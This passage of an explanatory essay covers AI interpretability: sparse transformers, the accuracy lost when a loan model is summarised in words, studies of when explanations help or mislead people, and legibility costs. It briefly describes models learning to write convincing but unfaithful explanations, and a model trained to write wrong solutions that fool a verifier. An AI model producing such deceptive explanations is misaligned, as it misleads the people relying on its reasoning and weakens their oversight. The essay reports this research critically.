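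Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole calculation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of each network that could perform a simple task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. One network needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One node detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and a later layer copied the right kind to the end.

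Reading the network this closely also exposed a fault. A model judged whether one list was inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

At a given size, sparser networks predict code less well, and training them takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also took about a day to interpret each of the three tasks they studied in detail. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that many of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained one by one, unlike the weights of ordinary networks. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still struggle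 to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, less than one per cent of Steerling's size.

### What one sentence leaves out

A company can avoid any loss of accuracy by keeping its network and describing it in a sentence. The loss is then in the description. Suppose a bank's network refuses people who have both late payments and heavy debts, unless they have a guarantor. Someone at the bank summarises this as "We refuse people who have late payments." There are eight ways to fill in a form with three yes-or-no questions:

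| Late payments | Heavy debts | Guarantor | Network | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Approve | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| No | Either | Either | Approve (4 forms) | Approve (4 forms) |

The summary is wrong for three of the eight forms. It omits the exception for guarantors and the fact that late payments matter only in combination with heavy debts.

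How often the summary is wrong depends on who applies. Suppose 80 out of 1,000 applicants have late payments, and 30 of those 80 also have heavy debts and no guarantor. The summary is wrong for the other 50, so the bank could truthfully say it is right for 95 per cent of applicants. But it is wrong for 50 of the 80 people with late payments, who are the most likely to care.

Plain English can accurately state a rule that has few conditions. "We refuse people with late payments and heavy debts unless they have a guarantor" is right for all eight forms and takes only 14 words. Rules with many conditions are harder to state. Thirty questions can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and if even a few dozen of these affect the decision in their own way, no sentence can list them. Most of these combinations are irrelevant to any one refused applicant, though, because they involve things that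 aren't on her form.

A sentence explaining a single refusal can also leave out how close the decision was. Suppose the bank trains five equally accurate networks from different random starting weights, and they score an applicant 0.41, 0.46, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.63. She needs 0.60 to be approved, and the bank uses the first network. "We refused you because of your late payments" may be true of that network, but she would probably like to know that another would have approved her. The bank could tell her this in one more sentence, but it might not want to.

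The missing information can also be the contrast, meaning the alternative that the actual outcome is compared with. In an example from Sarkar, a boy whose mother asks why he ate his brother's dessert knows from the situation which alternative she means. A program that writes refusal letters has no such context, so its designers have to choose the contrast in advance. Sarkar concludes that no explanation is neutral, because somebody chose what it would be about.

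A January 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint compares explaining a network in words to making shadow puppets, which reduces a solid hand to a flat shape and loses most of the information about it. The comparison is fair, but an explanation that leaves out most of the detail can still answer a particular question, just as a shadow can show how many fingers someone is holding up.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

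Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people, which they first reported in 2018. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula, which used either two facts about the flat or eight. Those who saw the shorter formula were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its advice any more closely. On unusual flats, where the model made large errors, people who could see a formula were worse at correcting those errors than people who couldn't. The researchers thought the people who saw a formula had too much information to deal with.

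Experts can be misled too. MIT Technology Review describes another study involving Wortman Vaughan, in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart what a model relies on. The charts sometimes helped them spot missing data. More often, the professionals misread the charts or trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion.

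In a larger trial in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps should have shown that the biased model was relying on the wrong parts of the X-ray, but the difference of about two points could easily have been chance.

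Explanations in words seem to have a similar problem. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model and found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, for instance by adding an expression of uncertainty, people's estimates improved.

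Other studies have found that explanations can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People relied on it too much when its answers were hard to check. In hard mazes, explanations that made the answers easier to check reduced this overreliance. Kim and colleagues likewise found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

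These results suggest that explanations help people who can use them to check something. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations that only approximate a network can still make doctors and AI systems more accurate together, and can help doctors justify their decisions. The 1.5 points that the heat maps added to a good model fit this, but the results for the biased model don't. A refused applicant may be better placed than those clinicians to check an explanation. If the letter lists three late payments, she can check them against her bank statements, whereas a fluent paragraph about her "overall financial profile" gives her nothing to check.

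### Reasons made for an audience

In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that asking experts to justify themselves to the public can damage their work. Experts often act on reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they have to satisfy outsiders, they can keep acting on those reasons and invent different ones for the public, or they can act only on reasons that outsiders understand. Suppose an experienced loan officer notices that the details of an application don't quite fit together, in a way she has learned to associate with fraud. If her bank demands a reason that any customer would accept, she can refuse the loan and falsely blame the applicant's debts, or she can make a worse decision by ignoring what she noticed and approving the loan.

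Nguyen argues that oversight does some harm even when it works, but he doesn't conclude that experts should be left alone, because transparency also exposes corruption and prejudice. The loan officer's feeling about the application might be a prejudice against people with foreign names.

Training can lead to the same two outcomes in a network, even though a network has no reputation to protect. If developers reward a model for explanations that people find convincing, it will learn to write convincing explanations, whether or not they describe its computation. If they restrict it to concepts people already understand, as in a strict concept bottleneck, it has to ignore everything else. Unlike the loan officer, a model can be compared with a copy that never had to give reasons. Developers can train two copies, require readable reasoning from only one, and measure the difference.

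In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve school maths problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answers, its written solutions became harder for people to check. They then rewarded correct solutions that a smaller model could verify, and trained another model to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. People with limited time became better at checking the solutions, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correct answers alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

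The loss in performance isn't always so large. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an early version of its R1 model mixed languages in its reasoning. The company added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read and slightly lowered the model's performance. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests avoiding this loss by leaving the original model as it is and training a second one to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. This is sensible for maths, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. For a loan refusal, it would bring back Nguyen's first problem, because the second model could write a good reason that wasn't the bank's. Training that rewards or punishes what a model writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

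### When nobody has to explain

Most people would probably choose Hinton's AI surgeon because it cures 90 per cent of patients, but neither that cure rate nor any other average would help a patient discover that the hospital's records give her the wrong blood group. The refused loan applicant could be in the same position if her three late payments belong to someone else with the same name. Even if the bank's network is accurate, unbiased and thoroughly tested, she has no way to learn that she should correct her file unless she gets an explanation, and one that names the late payments is enough.

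Patients may want reasons even when knowing them wouldn't change the treatment. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that doctors can use a reliable system without understanding it, just as they use drugs whose workings are unknown. But medicine also involves relations between people, and a patient whose doctor can't explain the choice of treatment has lost something that a better cure rate doesn't replace. Hatherley lists related concerns, including that opacity makes it harder to decide who is responsible when a patient is harmed. A doctor who followed a program whose reasoning nobody could check can say she had no reason to doubt it, while the developer can say the doctor made the decision.

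People who don't look inside a system can also miss what it depends on. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds of random changes and selection, as Nautilus describes, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its parts weren't connected to the rest, yet it stopped working without them. Thompson found that it relied on faint electrical interference between neighbouring parts. It failed when he copied the design to other components, and even when the temperature changed. Temperature was an unintended input to the circuit, and tests at a constant temperature would never have revealed it.

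The column in Mint recommends monitoring what systems do instead of relying on explanations as the main safeguard. A financial AI agent, for instance, wouldn't have to explain why it bought a currency, but monitoring would stop it if it exceeded a risk limit. This is good advice for preventing foreseen harm, but it would not help the woman whose file contains another person's late payments, because refusing her breaks no limit.

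The main alternatives catch different mistakes:

| Safeguard | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past cases | High scores for borrowers who then default | The asthma rule, because the test records contain the same pattern |
| An audit that changes inputs | Different decisions on forms that differ only in race | Somebody else's late payments on an applicant's file |
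| A checked explanation for each person | A false entry on her form | Bias that shows only when someone compares many decisions |

A bank that decides thousands of loans a year could afford all three. For many other uses, even one explanation may not be worth producing. Sarkar notes that explanations take programmers' time, computing power and energy, and that companies that sell AI by the amount of computation may charge extra for them, so that only richer users get them. He also cites interviews and diary studies in which people who used film recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted to know the reasons for them.

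When a company explains a decision, it can also state how well the explanation matched the network. That figure has to cover the people the explanation is about. If the bank labels its summary about late payments "correct for 95 per cent of applicants", it will mislead applicants with late payments if the summary is correct for only 30 of those 80 people. Giving the lower figure would be honest, and would probably lead the bank to write a better summary. The bank can check a statement about one person's refusal, such as "With no late payments, you would have been approved", by running the application again without the late payments, and can tell the applicant that it has done so. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people take notice when an explanation's wording reflects how reliable it is, though the experiments tested quiz answers rather than decisions with personal consequences,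 such as a mortgage refusal.
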